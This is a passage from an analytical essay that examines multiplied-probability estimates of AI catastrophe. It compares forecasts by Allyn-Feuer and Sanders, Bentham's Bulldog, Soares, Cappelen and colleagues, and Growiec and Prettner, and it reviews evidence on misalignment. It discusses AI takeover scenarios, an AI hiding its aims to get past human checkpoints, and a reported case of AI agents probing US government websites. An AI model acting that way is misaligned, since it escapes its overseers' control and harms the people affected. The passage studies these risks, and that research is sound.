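Kaufman's best example of estimating in stages successfully is the conversion funnel. To predict how many people will buy something, a business estimates the share who get through each step and multiplies. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures. It may work better because a shop measures the share who pay only among people who have already filled a basket, so its figures are conditional without anyone having to imagine the earlier steps being met. Nobody can measure how often governments correct a power-seeking AI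 that has done a trillion dollars of damage, so the success of funnels only weakly supports multiplying guesses about AI.

### Experiments on conjunctions and lists

Psychologists have found that people misjudge the probability of combined events in both directions. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet has only a 48% chance of winning. A third bet paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to this one, although the seven tries have a 52% chance. They seemed to judge each combination by the probability of one draw, so they overestimated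 the chance that every draw would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be.

Like the Linda experiment, Bar-Hillel's result supports Pinker's suspicion about long arguments. But multiplying the probabilities of the seven draws would have given the right answer, so the result is evidence against judging a chain by feel, not against multiplying.

A different effect, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called unpacking, is that a possibility seems more probable when someone spells out what it includes. In 1994 they asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average estimate of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

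Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a related effect in 1978 with fault trees, the diagrams in which engineers list the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed reasons why a car might not start, with a last branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed branches that accounted for a large share of failures, people should have raised their estimate for the last branch from about 8% to about 47%, but they raised it only to about 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

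Each premise in a chain leading to AI catastrophe could fail, so the chain is also a list of ways the catastrophe might not happen. Unpacking therefore suggests that people who work through ten premises will overestimate the chance that at least one fails, and so arrive at too low a probability of catastrophe. A long list of ways AI could kill everyone would push their estimate too high instead.

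So the likely direction of the error depends on how someone arrived at the number. A product of many cautious guesses is probably too low if most of the stages are likely, and a direct estimate for an argument with many necessary steps is probably too high. The superforecasters and Kokotajlo both gave direct estimates higher than the products of their figures for the separate premises. Either error would produce a gap in that direction, so the gaps can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The experiments can't show this either, because they used marbles, deaths and cars, for which somebody knew the right answer.

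### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains one of the longest staged estimates about AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had studied semiconductor physics. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less and is already deployed on a large scale.

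| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Not there, but far more capable than in 2023 |
| A way for AI to learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | Unproven for most jobs |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Met for some computer work, unknown for the rest |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Far short of the numbers needed |
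| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | Chip sales well ahead of the 2023 trend |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | No derailment so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Short pauses after AI incidents |
| No derailment by war | 70% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | No derailment so far |

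The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but this is neither the probability of catastrophe nor an upper bound on it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that an AI that needed to design only one lethal weapon wouldn't have to be cheap or versatile.

On algorithms, they pointed to four tasks that AI had failed to master after years of effort: walking, simulating a worm with 302 neurons, driving, and reading medical scans. Waymo now sells driverless rides to the public in several American cities, which they had said wouldn't surprise them within the decade. Progress has been faster on computer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put GPT-4, the leading model when they listed those four tasks, at about three and a half minutes. By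 May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These are mostly software tasks, so the results are little evidence about cooking or nursing.

The argument for the step about learning is that an AI that learned the way people do might still be in training in 2043. People take twenty or thirty years to learn skilled work, mostly by trying things one after another, and faster computers don't speed up physical tasks such as baking. To train an AI sooner, developers would need realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many machines that learn in parallel and pool what they learn. All three are easiest for software, because a computer can try a program and check the result in seconds. Success in software is therefore only modest evidence that AI will learn physical jobs as quickly.

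Their lowest figure, 16%, comes from an estimate that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. On 2023 hardware, that would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the price had to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They expected better chips to contribute one or two. The rest had to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. They spread their probability evenly over ten levels of computing the AI might need, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to tens of thousands of brains or more. Customers now pay for AI agents that do hours of programming, and nobody would pay $250,000 an hour for them. At least some skilled work must therefore need much less computing than the brain estimate implies, which should shift probability toward the lower levels.

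The chain has advanced least in robotics. They estimated that physical work on the necessary scale would take about 40 million new robots a year, and no maker of humanoid robots is anywhere near that. The chain has advanced further in chips. Nvidia's data-centre business was taking in about $4 billion a quarter when they wrote, and had been growing by about 50% a year, a pace they called "blistering". At that rate, it would have taken in roughly $16 billion a quarter by mid-2026. It actually took in $89 billion, according to Fortune (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, August 2026). Revenue grows faster than output when prices rise, so these figures overstate the growth in chip production, but sales this high also mean that no war, pandemic or depression has yet cut off the supply.

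They expected governments to act as AI grew more capable, and also considered that an advanced AI might warn people to slow down. The pauses so far have come from companies. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. A pause of weeks or months matters little to a 2043 deadline unless such pauses become regular.

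Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had kept the steps general and made the probabilities properly conditional. Conditioning raised some of the later figures. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. Conditioning also lowered some figures, because success at one stage can make a later stage less likely. Rival countries, for instance, might be more likely to start a war if they saw AGI coming. They also thought that the same framework made transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, so their tight deadline was a large part of why their estimate was only 0.4%.

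Even so, their chain has faults of the kinds Yudkowsky described. If people have built the robots, chip factories and power plants in large numbers by 2043, no war, pandemic or depression has prevented it. Multiplying by another 70%, 90% and 95% counts those dangers twice, unless the earlier steps assume that none of them happens. A footnote mentions that a different order of the steps might make more sense, but the paper doesn't pursue it. The robots may also be unnecessary, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge by inviting readers who think so to enter 100% for that step.

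Their figure for chips and power doesn't properly account for the step about cost. They considered seven sizes of requirement, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, gave each the same probability, and averaged the chances of meeting them to get 46%. But their limit of $25 an hour includes the cost of training. By their own figures, running enough AI workers to do a tenth of human labour at that price takes about 30 million wafers at most. If 100 million or more were needed, most would be for training, and the total cost would exceed the limit. Dropping the three largest sizes, which the cost step already excludes, and averaging the other four gives 79%. However, they calculated the 16% for the cost step from running costs alone, so it should be somewhat lower if the limit also covers training.

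The 16% is also sensitive to whether a cost of exactly $25 an hour counts as a success. It is the total probability of the combinations of computing need and chip progress that bring the cost below $25. Several combinations in the grid come to exactly $25, and the 16% treats them as failures. Counting them as successes raises it to about 25%.

Suppose a reader sets cost to 25%, robots to 100%, chips and power to 79%, and avoiding war, pandemics and depression to 100%. The total then rises from 0.4% to about 3%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought unlikely to be right. To reach 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, the reader would also have to raise the first two steps, algorithms and learning, to about 90% each. Faulty multiplication therefore accounts for a good part of the gap between their estimate and the judges', and the rest depends on how hard it is to build an AI that can learn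 almost any job.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, has published two estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe that multiply the probabilities of successive steps. One accompanied a short post that set out the basic argument in four premises. He gave a 50% chance that people build superintelligent AI in the next decade, 60% that it pursues long-term goals, 30% that nobody manages to align it, and 70% that an unaligned system then kills everyone or does something similarly bad. These multiply to 6.3%, which he offered only as a rough guide to the size of the risk.

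Readers can learn very little from the 6.3%. His probabilities might all be well judged, but someone who had no idea about any of the four premises and put 50% on each would get almost the same answer, 6.25%. That person's answer would double to 12.5% if the argument were split into three premises, and halve to about 3.1% if it were split into five.

His other estimate came in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

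| Way to escape, if the earlier ones fail | Chance of escape | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

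The two estimates are inconsistent. The 6.3% covers only superintelligence that arrives within a decade, while the 2.6% covers its arrival at any time up to the very distant future, so the 2.6% should be the larger. Replacing the 50% chance of superintelligence in the four-premise version with the review's 90% would give 11%, more than four times the review's figure. Much of the gap comes from alignment. The four-premise version has a 30% chance that alignment fails. In the review, alignment fails only if ordinary training and better methods both fail, each with a 30% chance, so the combined chance is 9%.

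Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier escapes had failed, and that people who hear a long argument often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages if he passed the first few, while a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone.

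Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied at length to the review and accused it of all three errors. His best evidence is about conditioning. Bentham's Bulldog listed steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted behaviour, as one reason to hope that researchers would find better methods. But that stage of the argument assumes that ordinary training has already failed, and reinforcement learning was a central part of that training. Bentham's Bulldog therefore counted the same reason for optimism twice.

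Harms first thought the review relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide training. He later added that the review may have referred to ordinary alignment methods in general, and that parts of his criticism might fail as a result. The broader reading makes the double counting worse, because it leaves fewer methods for the next stage that haven't already failed.

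Harms asked why ordinary training and better methods were separate stages. Merging the two, each with a 70% chance of success, would give a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. This doesn't change the product, but it makes the claim easier to judge, because 91% looks more like a confident prediction about an unsolved problem than two modest-looking figures do.

The charge of drifting toward the middle is harder to prove. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that an "outside view", a judgement based on general experience rather than the details, leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Harms objected that a forecaster can't invent a specific imaginary world and then use general uncertainty to pick a number for it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show whether the right number is higher or lower.

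On optional stages, Harms listed several routes that the five escapes don't cover. People could use a perfectly obedient AI to commit an atrocity. One rogue system could do terrible damage even if nearly all the others were safe, and humanity could lose power gradually. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate 8%, three times his 2.6% for misalignment. The 2.6% is therefore a fair answer to how likely that one route is, but quoting it as his whole estimate of the danger from AI would leave out the larger part.

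Harms objected most strongly to the hope of a shutdown after a near-disaster. The AI would have to frighten people, and they would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, and called the 60% estimate "insanely overconfident". But Harms had just condemned this method, and his one in three is as suspect as the original product because his five steps also depend on each other. People frightened enough to unite and fight would probably be frightened enough to keep the ban.

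The dispute affects the total less than its tone suggests. Replacing 60% with one in three raises the total from 2.6% to 4.3%. If removing the repeated arguments also cut the chance of finding better alignment methods from 70% to 40%, the total would be 8.6%. That is more than three times the original and above the 5% that Harms treats as the lowest estimate a reasonable person could hold if superintelligence is built. It is still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

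Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. This removes the double counting, but a reader could no longer tell that he and Bentham's Bulldog differ mainly about whether training will produce safe systems, which Harms considers the hardest disagreement to resolve.

### Signs of a badly estimated chain

These checks apply to any staged estimate, whether its conclusion is reassuring or alarming. Each one gives the likely direction of the error, if there is one.

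- **The later numbers ignore the earlier stages.** Cover up the earlier stages and estimate a later one again. If the answer is the same and the stages share a cause, such as a strong candidate or rapid technical progress, the product is probably too low.
- **A reason appears twice.** If an argument supports one escape, it can't support the next at full strength once that escape has failed. Repetition makes the chance of escaping too high.
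- **Coin tosses give the same answer.** Replace every probability with 50%. If the product barely moves, the number of stages may be doing more work than the evidence.
- **Nobody would defend the merged stage.** Combine two neighbouring stages and state the result as one claim. If its author finds that claim too bold, at least one of the two numbers needs to change.
- **The outcome can happen without a stage.** The stage is then optional, and multiplying by it makes the product too low.
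- **A stage can't fail once the earlier ones have happened.** Its probability should be 100%, and anything less counts the same danger twice.
- **The stages have different deadlines or outcomes.** A chain that begins with AI in the next decade and ends with extinction at any time needs a single deadline before anyone multiplies.
- **The direct estimate is several times the product.** The forecaster may have left out a route, drifted toward the middle on the stages, or been carried along by a good story. The gap alone doesn't show which.
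- **There is no product at all.** Someone who calls every premise plausible and moves straight to a confident conclusion has probably overrated it, as Bar-Hillel's participants overrated seven red marbles in a row.

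## Looking for other routes to catastrophe and to survival

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, even without error, gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes his model as conjunctive because disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The entry's example of a disjunctive model comes from Nate Soares.

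### Soares and Lifland on what has to go right

In 2022 Soares thought that catastrophe would happen by default, and that survival would need a long series of unlikely events. He put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. He complained that people kept misreading him as predicting that such a series would end in catastrophe, and couldn't see how he was so sure of it.

His list of what has to go right has three parts:

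- **The state of the world.** There has to be some way of using early AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. A leading developer has to know of it, accept it and have enough time to make its own system safe, and governments mustn't wreck the attempt.
- **The technical work.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have such a system to study.
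- **The developer itself.** Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff mustn't leak the technology or split into rival groups.

If each part had a 50% chance, independently of the others, humanity would have a 12.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith and Soares apply the same arithmetic to opposite outcomes. Carlsmith's chain has six conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, so we survive if any one fails, whereas Soares lists conditions that must all hold for survival, so we die if any one fails. Neither way of setting out the problem can settle their disagreement about what happens when one thing goes wrong.

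As one of his readers pointed out, Soares's version also depends on a premise he didn't list, that an unaligned AI would defeat us. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives some support for this premise. It argues that an AI that could do science and engineering has many possible advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform us quickly. This is a good disjunctive argument that machines will be better scientists, but a weaker one that they would win a conflict, because even a brilliant scientist needs laboratories, power and time.

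Eli Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith asks how likely a catastrophe is, while Lifland wanted to ask how likely people are to reach a position where catastrophe has become very unlikely. He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to picture one dangerous system, or one set of them, and to forget how many developers might build others.

Suppose twenty developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 64%. If they all use the same safety method, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance is still 5%. Lifland's complaint is therefore strongest if developers make different mistakes.

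Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures would bring in too much, including misuse of obedient systems, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody releases a disastrous system. Lifland accepted that his approach would make the project harder, but still thought a forecaster had to know which states would be stable enough. Routes outside the six premises added only five to ten percentage points to his own estimate of 30%.

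### Critch and Tsimerman's five categories

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, have tried to list every way AI could lead to all or almost all people being killed. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, they sort these routes by who intends to kill and write one scenario for each.

| Who intends to kill | How nearly everyone dies in the scenario |
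|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights, outvote and outproduce people, and cover farmland with solar panels |
| States | Drone fleets retaliate automatically whenever somebody crosses a "red line", until the whole world is at war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases pathogens and fails to bargain with a vaccine that only it has |
| Individuals | Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until the plan works |
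| The AI itself | A social-media AI gets hold of a stronger system's code, and the two take over and later use living things as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman count an attack on some people that ends up killing nearly everyone as intentional, by analogy with the law of murder. They put a scenario that fits several categories in the first one it fits, so a forecaster can add up the five categories' probabilities without counting any future twice.

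The five categories cover every possible case, but only because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. That completeness doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. Their list is useful for finding what a chain has missed. Carlsmith's route, for example, belongs mainly in the last row, so his 5% estimate includes little or no risk from wars between states or from terrorists. The list itself leaves out falling birth rates and any permanent loss of control in which people stay alive.

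Four of the five scenarios, all except the terrorists', depend on robots that can do most physical work. If robots stay too clumsy for that, those four fail together, though other scenarios in the same categories might not need robots.

### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), approach the problem from the side of survival. They begin with an argument for catastrophe that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and the paper describes two main ways for each of them to fail:

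- **Technical plateau:** the science of building such systems proves too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They consider a period of a few thousand years. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't include a future in which machines hold political power but leave people much freedom in their private lives. Dung would count that as disempowerment.

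A technical plateau would have to hold even though AI systems can help improve one another. It would also have to stop AI short of human level, because millions of human-level machines in charge of factories and weapons might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics answer that larger language models won't learn to plan and that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues think such limits matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

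A ban requires governments to agree that AI is dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. But small accidents are unlikely to persuade everyone, and large ones are less likely to happen. People would also have to blame the AI itself and believe that no simple fix would prevent a repeat. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the development of airships, yet cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The paper's other main precedent is the halt in building American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That halt has already weakened, since two new reactors began operating in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and a ban on AI would have to last far longer.

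An AI could be aligned in this sense without being benevolent, for example if it cared only about obscure mathematics. But this kind of alignment may be hard to achieve, because companies want AI workers that will help them beat their competitors, almost any goal uses resources that people also need, and people will try to control systems that may resist. An AI that flew off into space and left us alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because its makers would build another that stayed.

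Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and new abilities can appear before anyone has safeguards against them. Developers who have a safe system tend to build a more powerful one. Small risks accumulate, so a 0.1% chance of destruction each year becomes a chance of about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand.

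Bans and oversight look much less promising over such a long period than over a few decades. Someone asking about the risk by 2070, as Carlsmith did, could accept all these obstacles and still be fairly hopeful.

### Running the numbers

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the calculation multiplies four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. They try it on several imaginary forecasters:

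| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the probabilities of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%.

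The paper contains two slips. It says the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but it is the pessimist's chance of destruction that is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is less than three times the pessimist's. The paper also reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for a forecaster who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

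Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus have an 80% chance of saving us, they point out, alignment and oversight need a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk to 5%. They think this commits optimists to quite strong views. But two stories with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of 75%. A person could even put the risk at 1% without being very confident in any one story. If all four stories have the same chance, each needs only about 53% to bring the total risk below 5%, about 68% for 1%, and about 82% for 0.1%.

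The number of stories also affects the total, as the number of premises did in Bentham's Bulldog's four-premise estimate. The paper allows for a fifth story, for any other way to survive, but doesn't estimate its probability.

Critch and Tsimerman's categories show how much the alignment story has to cover. A machine that obeyed a terrorist trying to kill everyone wouldn't help humanity survive, so a forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance must mean that powerful systems would also refuse such orders.

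### When safeguards fail together

Safeguards can share a cause of success or failure, which a forecaster who considers each one separately will miss. Suppose there are four safeguards, and the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Each safeguard has an 80% chance of working in a competent world and a 20% chance in an incompetent one. Considered separately, each has a 50% chance of failing, so the forecaster multiplies four halves and gets a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The correct answer is 20.6%, more than three times as high, because each failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, which makes the next failure more likely. If she estimates each safeguard's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones failed, the figures are 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%.

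Very low estimates are even more sensitive to a shared cause of failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one problem, such as machines that can hide their aims from everyone, defeats all four safeguards. Each safeguard could still have a 90% chance of working overall, as the strong optimist believes, but the risk would be 5% instead of 0.01%.

On Soares's list, correlation instead raises the chance of survival, because survival needs everything to go right. In the same two worlds, three requirements with a 50% chance each would all go right 26% of the time, about twice the 12.5% for independent requirements. Soares conceded that however many problems he listed, the chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He still thought that chance was small, citing the US government's handling of Covid-19. His 90% therefore depends much more on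 his low opinion of institutions than on the length of his list.

One safeguard can also weaken another by working well. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without any deaths to prompt a ban, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think safety researchers should plan how to turn an accident, or a near miss, into a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

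### Hanania's eight reasons and the checkpoints argument

Sceptics can do the same by listing reasons for survival. Hanania gave eight reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, including that machines may not seek power. He treated the reasons as largely independent, and catastrophe is possible only if all eight are wrong. If they are independent and each has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is 17%. This is an upper limit on the risk, since humanity might survive for some other reason.

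Some of Hanania's readers objected that a worrier could just as easily list eight ways for AI to kill everyone. Another reader defended him, saying that several reasons for safety can be true at once, whereas humanity can die only once, so the ways of dying must share a limited amount of probability. But several lethal dangers can also exist at once, as when a patient has two fatal illnesses. In either list, a new item adds to the total only in cases where all the earlier ones fail, and those failures can make the new item less likely too. Someone who learns that machines do seek power, for instance, should also become less hopeful that they will be easy to align.

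The "checkpoints for intervention" argument makes a similar claim about human choices. Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips, and so would have reason to keep us alive until it had a fully automated economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if computers tried to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

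Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the argument out as premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being unable to shut it down.
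3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.

Conclusion: people are able to prevent an existential threat from superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints after superintelligence unconvincing. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself where nobody could switch them all off. They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint. But developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, which is difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers understand little of how these systems work. Developers would also have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument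 rightly stresses human choice but faces serious obstacles.

The objection about later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If the system is better than us at virtually everything, it can presumably get past our checks, much as Dung's "capable" AI wins by definition. But weaker systems may come first, and people could catch them and learn from them. The evidence about cooperation has changed a little since 2023. OpenAI has paused training after its own agents misbehaved, so a developer will sometimes stop on its own, but that is far from a ban that binds every rival.

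A larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't show that catastrophe is improbable. People may be able to intervene but not do so, so the argument must also assume that they will use at least one of their opportunities. If five independent checkpoints each had a 50% chance of stopping a catastrophe, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that an AI will hide its aims well enough to get past all five, the chance that they all fail is at least 20%.

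### Adding too many routes

Listing routes to catastrophe can produce an error that mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy. Thirty independent routes with a 10% chance each would make catastrophe 96% likely, and people can always think of more. Often they call the case for doom "disjunctive" without calculating the combined probability. Engineers can list thousands of ways for an airliner to crash, but almost every flight lands safely.

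Critch and Tsimerman's five scenarios can show how overlap affects the total risk. Suppose each has a 10% chance. Adding the chances gives 50%, and treating the scenarios as independent gives 41%. Now suppose that four of them need capable robots, which have a 20% chance of arriving, and that each of the four has a 50% chance if they arrive. Each scenario still has a 10% chance overall, but the total falls to 27%.

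Assuming the same risk every year can also exaggerate the total. The 0.1% annual risk that came to 63% over a thousand years might be an average of two equally likely possibilities, an annual risk of 0.2% and an annual risk of zero. In that case the total is 43%, because each safe century makes it more likely that oversight works and the annual risk is zero. This weakens the argument that small risks must eventually destroy us, though 43% is still high.

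### A model with steps and alternatives

Most realistic models combine steps that must all happen with steps that are alternatives. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities, each on the assumption that events have reached that point:

- p₁: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
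- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

Their formula is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both routes need the AI to arrive and take over, so p₁ and p₂ appear in both terms. After that, it is enough for the AI's goals to be bad from the start (p₃) or to go bad later (p₄). The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the routes from overlapping, since goals that were bad from the start can't also go bad later.

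In the April 2026 version, the four probabilities in the row "Aligned ASI Possible" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) are 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%. The chance of arrival and takeover is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Bad goals from the start contribute 0.63 × 0.4, or 25.2%. Goals that go bad later contribute 0.63 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22.7%. The total is 47.9%, which appears in the table as 48%, next to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 50%. Growiec and Prettner chose the four inputs themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to Hinton.

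The formula shows that closing one route may help only a little. If researchers ensured that the AI's goals were good at the start, p₃ would fall to zero, but the total would fall only from 48% to 38%, because there would be more futures in which good goals could later go bad. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve both terms and reduce the total to 24%.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Their formula therefore assigns no risk to a future in which people stay in charge of powerful AI, although states, companies or terrorists could still use it to kill. The omission matters most when the other figures are low. Their row for superforecasters uses 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.38%. If powerful AI that never took over had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, that would add 0.9 percentage points, more than twice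 as much as the formula's two routes combined.

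## Grading the evidence for each premise

Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an answer for any four probabilities, however little evidence supports them. Critics who call the case for AI existential risk speculative are usually objecting to poorly supported probabilities like these. The objection may be fair for only some of the premises, so each premise needs its own test.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its probability is above zero and further observation or research could settle the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because everybody agrees that it could happen. The definition comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it.

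Evidence that could settle the matter comes in four grades:

- **Observed in the world:** it has happened with a real system, outside any test meant to bring it about.
- **Shown in experiments:** researchers have produced it under conditions they control.
- **Extrapolated from a trend:** it hasn't happened, but something measurable is moving toward it.
- **Supported by argument alone:** people have reasons to expect it but no measurements that bear on it directly.

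A grade describes the kind of evidence for a premise, so one with a low grade can still be probable. For example, "Extinction would be permanent" rests on argument alone, but it is certain.

The grade also depends on how strong a version of the premise is being assessed. Every day, AI systems do things their makers didn't intend. The argument for existential risk depends on the much stronger claim that systems capable of defeating humanity will have unintended aims and that nobody will correct them in time. A worrier who grades the mild claim and a sceptic who grades the strong one will disagree about the evidence even if they have read the same papers.

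### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, concluded that the evidence on misaligned power-seeking was "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what its designers intended. In one case, a health-care system in use in 2019 used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients, so the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients.

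She found less evidence of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In one example, researchers trained a program on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. All her examples were demonstrations, and none had harmed anyone.

She had arguments, theorems and toy environments as evidence for power-seeking, but no convincing real-world case. Language models had produced statements that they wanted power, but she pointed out that they may do so only because their training text contains similar sentences.

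Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Most still thought the evidence was at least somewhat speculative. One explanation for the lack of evidence was that AI systems in 2023 didn't pursue goals consistently enough to seek power. This implied that more persistent systems would start to seek power if concerns about the risk were right. By 2026, companies were running such systems for days at a time.

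### Capability: a steep trend with a disputed meaning

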